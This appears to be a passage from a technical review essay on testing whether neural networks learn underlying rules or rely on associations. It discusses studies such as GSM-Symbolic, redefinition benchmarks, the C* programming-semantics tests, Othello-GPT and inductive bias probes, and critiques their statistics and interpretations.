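Zhao and colleagues base their explanation on mutual information, the numerator of the ratio above. A large hundreds digit in one of the four numbers makes a large total more likely, so it carries some information about the thousands digit of the answer. But knowing that one number ends in 9 doesn't help predict the last digit of the total, because the other three numbers end in random digits. They prove that no single input digit carries any information about the hundreds, tens or units digit of the answer unless the carry into the next higher column is also known. A network that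 starts with the strongest single association will therefore learn the thousands digit first.

To check this, they replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The networks then failed to learn the lower digits, and most error rates stayed near chance for hundreds of thousands of steps. In a second version, they kept the correct answers but ignored errors in the thousands digit, and the error rates for the three lower digits again stayed at about 90%. Under the carry rule, the units digit doesn't depend on the thousands digit, so this is strong evidence that the networks were not learning by that rule.

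The order of learning still doesn't show what the finished network does, because a learner could begin with rough estimates and end up with the full procedure. Zhao and colleagues found more direct evidence by training a network to put four numbers in order. Its final test error was only 1.7%, but some of its errors mixed up the digits of two numbers. Given 6589 and 6682, for example, a network might write 6582 and 6689, neither of which was in the list. Such errors occurred on 6.6% of the lists in which the hundreds digits and the last digits of two similar numbers implied opposite orders, and on 3.6% of the lists in which they implied the same order. A procedure that compared digits from the left and stopped at the first difference would never reach the last digits of these numbers.

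Larger networks still did not learn the digits in the order the carry rule uses, from right to left, and neither did networks that wrote out their working. A pretrained model with a billion parameters also learned the higher-place digits first when the researchers fine-tuned it on the same sums.

### New nouns

Withheld cases can also test for a more abstract kind of rule. Children who learn that balls are round and blocks are square come to expect a new noun to name things of one shape. Psychologists call this an overhypothesis, a generalisation about generalisations. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, tested whether small transformers learn one from sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". Each of 32 invented nouns always appeared with the same shape word ("mundi" for "blicket"), while the colour and texture words varied.

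Every model preferred the right shape word to a wrong one 100% of the time for nouns it had seen in training. For new nouns, accuracy was about 50%, which is chance level. Cacioli concludes that the models memorised individual nouns and formed no general expectation.

The main test cannot support that conclusion. The model sees a new noun without any example and must choose between two shape words, one of which the experimenter has assigned to the noun. A learner that was certain the noun goes with a single shape still could not know which one, so it would also score 50%.

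In a second, fairer test, Cacioli put one example of a new noun, "zull", in the prompt before asking about it. The right shape word moved up from an average rank of 5.65 to 4.28, but it moved up almost as far, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The example had made its shape word more likely in general rather than tying it to "zull". Even in this test, the models may have failed because they could not distinguish one new noun from another. Training had never adjusted the vectors for the new nouns, and the models' internal states for them were nearly identical.

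The best evidence for local association comes from a version of the data in which some nouns went with a fixed shape and others with a fixed texture. For the texture nouns, models chose correctly 98–100% of the time when the wording of the sentence indicated the type of noun, but only 14–24% of the time when the noun was the only cue. Cacioli accepts that the models may have relied on wording partly because the training sentences followed very few patterns.

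### Word problems with changed details

The second kind of test became widely known through mathematics. GSM8K is a popular set of school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of its questions into templates, generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. It also included harder versions with extra clauses that affect the answer, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

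| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names made little difference to average accuracy, changing the numbers lowered it more, and adding irrelevant clauses lowered it most. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then twice the first number, and five of the last batch are rather small. The total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Several models did no better when the prompt included eight worked versions of the same question without the distracting clause.

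Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models match questions to similar ones in their training data instead of reasoning. For the changed names and numbers, the statistics are too weak to carry that claim. The researchers compared the 50 new scores of each model with its score on the original questions, and treated the original score as exact. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected to this in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), because the original score is itself an estimate from only 100 questions. For a score of 87%, the standard error is

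√(0.87 × 0.13 / 100) ≈ 3.4 percentage points

Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that the declines are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but they doubt that more statistical testing would add much.

GSM-Symbolic also emphasizes how much scores varied between sets of 100 new questions. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 percentage points apart, with a standard deviation of 3.0. But this spread is no larger than chance alone would produce, since a model with an independent 79% chance of answering each question correctly would have a standard deviation of about 4.1. The variation does show that the model solved some problems with one set of names and numbers but failed with another, which would not happen if it applied the rules flawlessly. The effect of adding irrelevant clauses, by contrast, is far too large to be sampling error.

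### Leaked, harder and ambiguous questions

Accuracy can fall on altered questions for several reasons other than a missing rule. One is contamination, which means that the original test questions were in the model's training data. The original score is then too high, and the fall measures how many answers the model had memorised. Mirzadeh and colleagues raise this possibility. The score on the altered questions is more informative than the fall, and GPT-4o got 94.9% of them right. For later models, contamination may instead inflate the score on the altered questions, because the GSM-Symbolic templates are public and may have entered their training data.

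The altered questions may also be harder. One template asks for the price of a phone call, and its longest version adds another change of rate and a discount. Any solver that sometimes makes mistakes will do worse with more steps, even if it knows the right method. The same problem affects a test by Zhao and colleagues, who gave ten open-source language models word problems with one to six additional purchases to add up. All ten did worse as the list grew, often because they left out a purchase or counted one twice. These errors are real, but a fair comparison needs other problems with equally many steps. Larger numbers explain less of the fall in GSM-Symbolic, since Gemma2-9B and Phi-3-medium added numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly when asked directly.

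One problem is to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyer plans to donate some of each. Both o1 models left the donated items out of the calculation, which Mirzadeh and colleagues count as an error. A pupil might well do the same, because numbers in school problems usually affect the answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that they would not expect such variation from a pupil who understood the mathematics, but checking this would require pupils' scores on the same questions.

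All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the stronger ones already handled every change better. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post about the frontier models of 2026, notes that people still commonly cite the 2024 results, but reports finding no follow-up work showing that the failures had disappeared. The old percentages are therefore poor evidence about current models, though they remain good evidence about the models in the table.

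### The same fact in the other direction

The direction of a question should not matter either. If Anna composed a song, the composer of that song is Anna. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned language models on invented facts that always named the person before the description, and found that the models could not supply the name when given the description. They called this the reversal curse.

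The failure disappears when the prompt includes the fact. If a model reads in the prompt that Anna composed the song, it can say who composed it. It can therefore apply the rule that links the two directions, but training on one direction did not store the fact in a form it could retrieve from the other. This is less surprising given next-token prediction, since a sentence that begins with "Anna" trains the network to predict the song from the name and never the reverse. An evaluator who asked only about facts from training would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the rule, when it had only failed to recall the fact.

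### Rescaling the units

A good alteration changes the correct answer by a known amount without making the question harder. Tan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given*, found one for vision-language models, which answer questions about images and video. A video alone doesn't show an object's size, because a small ball close to the camera can look like a large ball far away. Questions about speed or size therefore include a reference, such as the diameter of a ball.

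Suppose that the prompt multiplies the reference and every other distance it mentions by a factor α. It still describes the same video, and the correct answer is now exactly α times as large. On a log-log plot of the answer against α, a model that uses the reference fully gives a straight line with a slope of 1, and one that ignores it gives a flat line. In general,

answer(α) = answer(1) × α^s

where s is the slope. With s = 0.7, a tenfold change of scale multiplies the answer by 10^0.7, or about 5.

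Tan and colleagues tested eight models on 159 questions, with α ranging from 0.01 to 100. The median slopes were between 0.69 and 0.94, and every model was most accurate at the true scale. The accuracy score in the table below gives partial credit for close answers.

| Model | Median slope | Accuracy at true scale | Accuracy at 100 times the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.94 | 29.5 | 26.2 |
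| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.86 | 50.2 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.71 | 42.0 | 22.8 |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.69 | 45.4 | 17.8 |

The likely cause is what the models had learned about the usual size and speed of objects. Slopes were lowest for ordinary internet footage, with a pooled median of 0.42, and rose to 0.93 for clips with the background removed, where there is less to recognise. The instructions told the models to trust the reference even when it looked unusual, so reasonable doubt about an implausible object, such as a giant billiard ball, is not enough to explain the low slopes.

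Tan and colleagues also asked two of the models for ratios, which have no units, such as the factor by which a sliding block's stopping distance changes if the block becomes heavier. The correct factor is one, because mass doesn't affect the distance. Both models answered correctly on all 87 questions about changes that have no effect. But when asked for the distances in metres before and after such a change, the same models gave answers that differed by more than 10% in 95% and 77% of cases. Their measurements didn't follow the law that their ratios did. Even writing 10 mm instead of 1 cm changed most of their answers.

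The test is easy to set up incorrectly. Some questions also give the distance to the camera, and if an evaluator rescales the ball but not that distance, the prompt is contradictory and has no correct answer. On such questions, one model had a slope of 0.14 when only the ball was rescaled and 0.76 when the distance was rescaled too.

Because the correct change is known exactly, it can also serve as a training signal. Tan and colleagues took a small model's own answer at the true scale, multiplied it by α, and fine-tuned the model to give that result when the prompt was rescaled by α. For example, if the model's original answer was 38.4 cm/s, its target at 20 times the scale was 768 cm/s. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and the training took 32 minutes on a laptop.

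On simulated videos of a kind not seen in training, the median slope rose from 0.66 to 0.94 and average accuracy from 20.8 to 30.0. The slope was just as high at scales not used in training, so the model had learned more than five particular factors. On the original 159 questions, the slope rose only from 0.33 to 0.57. Tan and colleagues tried the remedy on just one model, with three billion parameters, so it is not yet clear how well it works in general.

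The control experiments show that training can easily lower the slope. Training on rescaled prompts with unchanged target answers reduced it to 0.06. Training on exact answers only at the true scale raised accuracy at that scale by 9.4 points but lowered the slope from 0.66 to 0.18. An ordinary benchmark would have recorded this as an improvement. A model can also have a slope of exactly 1 and still be wrong by the same factor at every scale, so an evaluator has to measure both accuracy and slope.

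## Giving familiar symbols new meanings

Tan and colleagues' rescaled prompts changed only numbers, and every word kept its usual meaning. Redefining a familiar symbol is a harder test, because the answer that training made likely is now wrong.

Suppose a prompt defines + as subtraction and then asks for 7 + 3. A model that applies the definition answers 4, while a model that relies on what usually follows "7 + 3 =" answers 10. Both would answer 10 without the redefinition, so the redefinition lets an evaluator tell them apart without controlling the training data. Among wrong answers, 10 suggests that the model used the old meaning of +, and 5 suggests that it subtracted incorrectly.

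To confirm that the old meaning of + caused the error, the evaluator must also define an unfamiliar symbol as subtraction and ask for the same calculation. A 2026 benchmark, described below, includes this comparison.

### Larger models, worse answers

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the 11 winning tasks in *Inverse Scaling*. One of them, Redefine, uses prompts such as "Redefine π as 462", followed by a question about the first digit of π. The model chooses between 4 and 3. People's answers matched the intended ones on every example in a sample of at least 50.

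In every series, the smallest model scored above chance and the largest did worse. In more than half of the series, the largest model was at or below chance. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to a "strong prior", meaning that larger models seem to rely more on information stored in their weights and less on the prompt. Other winning tasks followed the same pattern. In one, models were told to write a quote ending in "heavy" and given the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were increasingly likely to choose "fonder", and GPT-4 did worse on this task than any of the GPT-3 models.

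Most of these models had been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. In ordinary text, a question about the first digit of π nearly always has the answer 3, so a better text predictor may well favour 3. But training models to follow instructions did not reliably fix the problem. In a related task that required copying sentences with their mistakes intact, performance declined more strongly with model size in two series that had received such training.

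Jason Wei and colleagues tested Google's PaLM models on the prize tasks and found that on several of them, accuracy fell with size but recovered in the largest models, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. This may be because medium-sized models learn to do an easier task that resembles the real one, and only the largest can do the real one. For "A beagle is not a type of …", the easier task is to complete the sentence as if the "not" were missing.

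Performance on Redefine had not recovered in this way at the sizes tested. The largest PaLM model still scored at or below chance, and worse than the smallest. U-shaped scaling is a good reason not to extrapolate from small models to large ones, but these results don't show that increasing size alone would have enabled models to handle redefinition.

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) carried out a similar test with computer code in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*. In Python, a programmer can exchange the names of two built-in functions with a single line:

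len, print = print, len

After this line, "print" measures length and "len" prints. A function that prints the length of x must therefore contain len(print(x)) instead of print(len(x)). The researchers took 1,000 functions from public code and preceded each with a line that swapped two of the built-ins the function used. They then compared the probabilities a model assigned to the original code, which was now wrong, and to a corrected version.

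Every model preferred the wrong version every time. Accuracy was therefore zero at every model size, but the larger models in the GPT-3 and OPT families were more confident in the wrong version. Models trained on code mostly showed no clear trend. One weakness of the test is that the wrong versions were real code from GitHub, which the models may have seen in training, while the corrected versions were new.

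The researchers also showed chat models both versions and asked which was correct. OpenAI's models were right less than 4% of the time and Anthropic's 10–18%. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so the models systematically chose the familiar code.

A prompt can also change a whole convention instead of a single symbol. In base 9, for example, 35 + 27 is 63, because 5 + 7 makes one nine with three left over, whereas in base 10 it is 62. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2023) tested language models on changed conventions like this and found that they did worse than with the usual ones. This result is harder to interpret than that of the π task because the models' training data contains far less arithmetic in base 9 than in base 10, which could lower their accuracy even without interference from base 10.

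### Redefined constants and units

Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) extended the π task to 19 models in *Pitfalls of Scale*. They redefined 15 constants, including π, the speed of light and zero, and 16 units, for example by giving a minute 100 seconds. Some redefinitions gave a constant a new value close to the real one (π = 4.5), far from it (π = 500) or absurd (π = −10). Others replaced one constant with another, such as π with Planck's constant. The questions also varied in difficulty. For π, models had to give its first digit at the easiest level, multiply it by 3 at the next, and calculate the Earth's surface area at the hardest.

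Stringli and colleagues call an answer anchored if it would have been correct without the redefinition. The table shows results for three sizes of Meta's Llama 3 on the hardest questions, with each constant replaced by another of very different value. All figures are percentages of the 15 questions.

| Model | Correct without redefinition | Anchored, free answer | Anchored, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
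| Llama 3 8B | 53 | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 33 | 73 |
| Llama 3 405B | 73 | 53 | 93 |

The multiple-choice options included the old answer, which probably explains why the two larger models anchored more often in that format. Worked examples and chain-of-thought prompts affected how often models anchored but did not eliminate the problem.

Stringli and colleagues conclude that larger models are less flexible. The evidence is weak, because each answer counts for 6.7 percentage points and a model can only anchor to an answer it knows. In the free-answer format, the 8B model had 8 correct answers without the redefinition and 3 anchored answers with it, while the 70B model had 12 and 5. Most of the rise in anchoring from the 8B to the 70B model could therefore come from better knowledge of physics. The 405B model had 11 and 8, so it did anchor more often relative to what it knew.

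The correct answers to the hardest questions are also debatable. The question about the Earth's surface area does not mention π, and redefining a symbol does not change the Earth's size, so a model that gives the usual area has arguably answered correctly. Putting π = −10 into the formula gives a negative area. Stringli and colleagues cite perfect human accuracy on redefinition, but that figure comes from the earlier contest, which had simpler questions.

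Greater knowledge did not have the same effect on easier questions, nearly all of which named the constant. When constants had absurd new values, Llama 405B gave no anchored free answers at the two easier levels. Among all 19 models, those that got more of the original answers right tended to anchor less on mid-level questions about new values (correlations between −0.47 and −0.57). They tended to anchor more on the hardest questions in which one constant replaced another (correlation of about 0.67).

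Replacing one known constant with another caused errors even on the easiest questions, which are less open to dispute. When the two constants differed greatly in size, Mistral Large gave the anchored answer 67% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the newest models tested, gave it 33% of the time. These errors are better evidence of interference from old meanings than the answers about the Earth's surface.

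### A programming language with its rules in the prompt

In a formal language, it is clear exactly what a redefinition covers. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PLSemanticsBench, a benchmark whose programs are written in C*, a small language that resembles C and has integer variables, conditions and loops. The prompt contains the program and the semantics of the language, which are formal rules for what each kind of expression and statement does.

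The researchers wrote the semantics in two styles. Small-step semantics splits execution into very small steps, with a rule for each. The rule for adding two values is

if v₃ = v₁ + v₂, then ⟨v₁ + v₂, σ⟩ → v₃

where σ is the state of the program, meaning the current value of each variable. The rule allows a program to replace the expression v₁ + v₂ with its value, v₃. K semantics, the other style, uses fewer and coarser rules.

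They also made two altered versions of the language. In the first, familiar operators swap meanings: + with −, * with /, < with >, "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or". In the second, symbols from the rare Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords, and the rules define each symbol. The new symbol for addition does exactly what + normally does, but a model can infer this only from the prompt.

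A program sets x to 7 and y to 3, then sets z to x + 1 if x > y and to y + 1 otherwise. Normally, z is 8. In the swapped language, > means "less than" and + means "minus", so the condition is false and z is 3 − 1 = 2. A model that applies only the new meaning of > gets 4, and one that applies only the new meaning of + gets 6.

In the main task, a model predicts the final value of every variable in a program. The table shows the percentage of 162 short programs that selected models got right. The researchers adapted these programs by hand from existing code, and all the rules were written in K semantics.

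| Model | No rules | Standard rules | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 31 | 26 | 8 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini with chain of thought | 68 | 78 | 38 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with chain of thought | 75 | 75 | 56 | 3 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 84 | 41 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 82 | 71 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 94 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 100 | 94 | 97 |

The models already know languages that resemble C, and most can run these programs without any rules in the prompt, as the first column shows. A high score with standard rules therefore proves little about whether they follow those rules.

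### Conflict with old meanings

Llama scored 56% with unfamiliar symbols, so it could often run a program whose operators were defined only in the prompt. It scored 3% with swapped operators. The rules have the same structure in both versions, so the difference cannot be explained by an inability to apply supplied rules. Program length cannot explain it either, because the unfamiliar symbols split into more tokens and make the text longer. The remaining explanation is interference from the operators' old meanings.

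Comparing the columns roughly separates two causes of each model's losses. The drop from standard rules to unfamiliar symbols reflects the difficulty of working with symbols defined only in the prompt, and the further drop to swapped operators reflects the conflict between old and new meanings. GPT-4o-mini with chain of thought lost 40 points in the first drop and 36 in the second. o3-mini lost 16 and 43, so the old meanings were its main problem. Gemini lost 6 points with unfamiliar symbols and did slightly better with swapped operators.

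A single lapse can make the final values wrong, so a score of 3% does not mean that Llama failed to apply the new meanings 97% of the time. Writing out the steps did not prevent such lapses. When GPT-4o-mini did so, its score rose from 26% to 78% with standard rules but fell from 6% to 2% with swapped operators.

Thimmaiah and colleagues also checked whether the models could read the notation. Given an English description, the models had to pick the matching formal rule from five options, and then do the reverse. Each version of the language had 200 questions per task. Most models scored close to 100%, even on the swapped rules. Two of the weaker ones, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 14B, scored only about 80–90% when matching descriptions to small-step rules.

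The check makes it unlikely that most models failed because they could not understand the rules. The check alone cannot exclude overload, because identifying one rule out of five is much easier than keeping track of a whole set while running a program. The comparison with unfamiliar symbols helps address this, because it places a similar load on the model without a conflict between old and new meanings.

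The effect of the swap depended on the style of the rules. On the same programs with the same swap, QwQ 32B scored 71% with K semantics and 7% with small-step semantics. With unfamiliar symbols, it did well in both styles (82% and 86%, respectively). o3-mini handled the swap better with small-step semantics, scoring 63% compared with 41% with K semantics. An evaluator who tested only one style could therefore reach quite different conclusions about the same model, depending on the style chosen.

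In a second task, the variables keep their values until the last step, and the model only has to name the rules that apply. With K semantics, swapping the operators lowered o3-mini's score from 93% to 65% and GPT-5-mini's from 92% to 83%, while Gemini's barely changed. So a symbol's old meaning can mislead a model about which rule applies even when the model has almost no changing values to track.

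### Longer programs and newer models

Gemini's 97% is the study's best evidence that a model can adopt a whole set of meanings that conflict with its training. The programs in that test had a median length of 19 lines. Thimmaiah and colleagues also used a fuzzer, a tool that generates random programs for testing compilers, to produce programs with a median length of about 800 lines. Gemini's scores on these longer programs with K semantics were 69% with standard rules, 49% with unfamiliar symbols and 26% with swapped operators.

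Gemini lost about half of the 43 points when the symbols were merely unfamiliar, so conflict explains only part of the fall. With small-step rules, it scored 69% with the usual meanings, 47% with unfamiliar symbols and 39% with familiar symbols given new meanings, so the conflict added 8 points to the loss. Length was also a problem, since Gemini got only 73% of the long programs right when it had no rules to read and the operators had their usual meanings. Gemini could use new meanings, but only within a limited range, so this ability is closer to a heuristic than to a full structural rule.

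Size poorly predicted which models could handle the swap. Among three models that DeepSeek had trained to reason, the one with 14 billion parameters scored 2%, the one with 32 billion 21%, and the one with 70 billion 2%. They were built on different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it doesn't support a general law that larger models are worse at redefinition.

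None of the 11 models in the study came out in 2026. The newest of them did far better than GPT-4o-mini on short programs, so the lowest scores in the table are a poor guide to current systems. Gemini's results on long programs suggest that newer models should be tested on long programs too, because short ones may be too easy to reveal the problem.

### Judging whether a program is valid

Predicting a program's final state takes many correct steps. To find out whether this complexity had caused some of the failures, in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked for a much shorter answer. The model receives a C* program with the rules and must predict whether the program will run without a semantic error. If it predicts an error, it must also name the rule for that error.

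The researchers made the invalid programs by inserting one of five errors into valid ones, such as a division by zero or the use of a variable before its declaration. Redefining symbols can change which programs are valid. In the swapped language, for example, 8 / 0 is a valid multiplication and 8 * 0 is a division by zero.

The open-source models that Marinov and colleagues tested did especially poorly when operators were swapped or written with unfamiliar symbols, and did worse as programs became more complex. The researchers conclude that the models rely on what they learned in pretraining instead of systematically applying the rules. The results on the shorter task are good evidence that writing out long traces was not the only problem.

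The failures with unfamiliar symbols fit this conclusion less well, because those symbols have no familiar meaning for a model to fall back on. Difficulty applying the supplied rules seems a better explanation. The researchers chose symbols that each form a single token, so the failures were not caused by symbols being split into several tokens.

The swap also leaves many of the errors looking the same. It does not change declarations or the keywords "break" and "continue", so a model can spot an undeclared variable or a "break" outside a loop without using the new meanings. Swapped comparisons may still determine whether the program reaches the faulty line, though. Accuracy on division by zero would be a better test of whether a model uses the new meanings than average accuracy over all five errors.

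### A later sentence can reverse the instruction

A model may also adopt a redefinition and then abandon it. Goworek and Dubossarsky studied this in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (October 2026). They formed all 870 ordered pairs of 30 common words and told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret the first word of each pair as if it were the second, then complete a sentence.

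Suppose the instruction is to interpret "letter" as "mouse", and the sentence to complete is "The cat chased the tiny gray …". Averaged over all pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word ("letter" in this example) from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%, so the model was clearly using the new meaning.

Goworek and Dubossarsky then placed one more sentence between the instruction and the question, without saying how it related to the instruction. The table shows the four kinds of sentence they used, with short examples for the same redefinition.

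| Later sentence | How it relates to the instruction | Effect on the completion |
|---|---|---|
| The letter eats crumbs | Uses "letter" in the new sense | Almost none |
| She mailed the letter | Uses "letter" in its old sense | "Letter" becomes less likely, without a matching rise for "mouse" |
| The mouse eats crumbs | Uses the ordinary word for a mouse | Preference returns to "mouse" |
| She mailed the mouse | Suggests the opposite redefinition | Preference between the words reverses |

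Such sentences had little effect without the instruction, so the reversals came from combining the two. The pattern was similar when the researchers reworded the instruction. But the evidence comes from a single model of moderate size, and the 870 pairs are not independent because they reuse the same 30 words.

Whether a reversal is a failure depends on what the user meant. Goworek and Dubossarsky compare reversals with conversation, where people also interpret instructions in light of what is said next. Someone who hears "Put the kettle on" and then "Do we have some orange juice left?" may conclude that the speaker no longer wants tea, even though nobody withdrew the request.

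This defence works well for "The mouse eats crumbs". The instruction specifies how to interpret "letter", but not what to call a mouse. "The cat chased the tiny gray mouse" is therefore consistent with it, and the later sentence confirms that "mouse" still has its usual meaning. The model's answer is reasonable even though it reverses the effect of the redefinition.

A reversal after "She mailed the mouse" is harder to defend, because an odd sentence is weak evidence that the user wants to cancel a meaning they have just stated outright. The instruction and the sentence could also both be right if the two words had swapped meanings, so an evaluator would need to ask about both words before deciding whether the model was wrong.

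Some definitions are also meant to be binding. If a contract defines "day" as a working day, a later clause that uses the word loosely does not normally cancel the definition. A test of whether a model can keep to a definition should therefore state that the definition holds throughout, whatever later sentences suggest. The C* tests meet this condition because no line of a program can change the rules of the language. The kettle defence therefore does not apply, and a model that treats + as addition in the swapped version has made a mistake.

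## Checking whether an accurate predictor has learned the underlying law

The C* prompts stated the rules to apply, but a network trained on records of games, journeys or planetary orbits is given only what the rules produced. It may predict the next entry well because it has formed a world model, an internal representation of the states and laws behind the records. But a predictor can also be accurate without having learned those laws. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets from their elliptical orbits. His geometry didn't explain why planets move that way, and it didn't extend to other problems. Isaac Newton's laws of motion and gravity explained the ellipses and much else.

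### A board inside the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues published a study of Othello-GPT, a transformer they trained to predict the next move from the list of earlier moves. The training data contained no boards or rules, yet the network's predicted moves were almost always legal.

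Li and colleagues used probes to test whether the network kept track of the board. A probe is a small separate model that predicts some fact from the network's activations, the values its units compute for a given input. The probes predicted with high accuracy whether each square was empty, black or white.

A probe may find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the activations until the probe's output showed a disc of the other colour on a chosen square, then let the network continue. Its predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the edited board, even when no real game could have led to that board. This is strong evidence that the network used its internal board to choose moves, but it doesn't show whether the network would use the board for anything else.

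### Valid turns and impossible streets

Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less favourable result in 2024 with transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models nearly always gave turns that a driver could legally make, and they usually reached the destination. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' directions contained streets that don't exist, some of which ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. Because of these errors, a model forced to take a detour often failed to find a route to the destination, whereas a driver with a correct map could have planned a new one.

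Legal moves are a weak test because a model may not need the state to find them. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns, and every column is legal until it fills up. A program that ignores the board will therefore make legal moves for most of the game.

The taxi study used a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same junction and have the same destination, a model with a coherent map should accept the same onward routes after both. If they lead to different junctions, it should accept some onward routes after one but not the other. Models that predicted turns almost perfectly did badly on these comparisons.

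### The inductive bias probe

The Othello and taxi studies both examined a model on the task it was trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead looked at how a model learns a new task. They reasoned that a model with a world model should use it to generalise from a few examples, as a physicist would.

Their test, the inductive bias probe, starts from a world model that the researcher proposes. This consists of a set of possible states and a function φ that assigns a state to every input. In Othello, the input x is a list of moves and φ(x) is the resulting board. The test then has five steps:

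1. Give every state a label of 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, so that all inputs leading to the same state share a label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the pretrained model on 100 labelled inputs.
3. Record the labels that this copy predicts for other inputs.
4. Repeat the process until there are 100 copies, each fine-tuned on its own random labels.
5. Check how often the copies give two inputs the same label.

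Suppose a walker starts at the left end of a line with five positions and can step left, step right or stay. "Right, right, left" and "stay, right" both end at the second position. If a model that keeps track of position is fine-tuned to label the first sequence 1, it should also label the second sequence 1.

The labels of unseen states are arbitrary, so there is no accuracy to measure. Vafa and colleagues instead calculate two probabilities, where m is a fine-tuned copy and x and x′ are two inputs:

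respecting state = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

distinguishing state = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

Both are necessary, because a model that always answers 0 respects state perfectly but does not distinguish between states. The scores below are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The LSTM is a recurrent network.

| Model | Line: respects state | Line: distinguishes state | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes state |
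|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, not pretrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The pretrained models' top predictions were legal 100% of the time on the line and more than 99% of the time in Othello. But the transformer often treated sequences differently even when they ended at the same position. Pretraining did not raise either of the transformer's scores on Othello.

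Vafa and colleagues suspected that the models grouped together different boards that allow the same legal next moves. The results fit this idea. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the boards allowed the same moves and 0.63 when they didn't. They also fine-tuned a pretrained model of a different design to write out the whole board. Its boards were often wrong, but they frequently had the same legal moves as the true ones.

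A network with a low score can still have information about the board. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the models to predict which player had more discs, and pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy on this task from 75% to 96%. The network must therefore have learned something useful about the board, as the edits to Othello-GPT also suggest. The probe measures only whether a model treats the whole board as the natural unit when it has just 100 examples to learn from. Across the models, better probe scores went with better accuracy on three such fine-tuning tasks (correlations of 0.46 to 0.97).

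### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. For positions 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

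In Newtonian mechanics, the state of such a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Because these are continuous, the researchers replaced the coin tosses with simple linear functions of the state. They compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple model given the true state as input. When the transformer had to extrapolate, it gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

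They then tested the transformer on gravity itself. Newton's law gives the force between a sun of mass m₁ and a planet of mass m₂ at distance r:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits, and its predictions for the other points were poor. Next, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of the predictions gave five different formulas, including

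F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

The first does not contain the distance at all. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

The experiment shows that the predicted forces did not follow Newton's law, and that no other single law described them all. It does not show that the transformer contains any of the formulas that the search found. The search could combine only addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and inverses, so it had to describe any set of wrong forces with some odd mixture of these.

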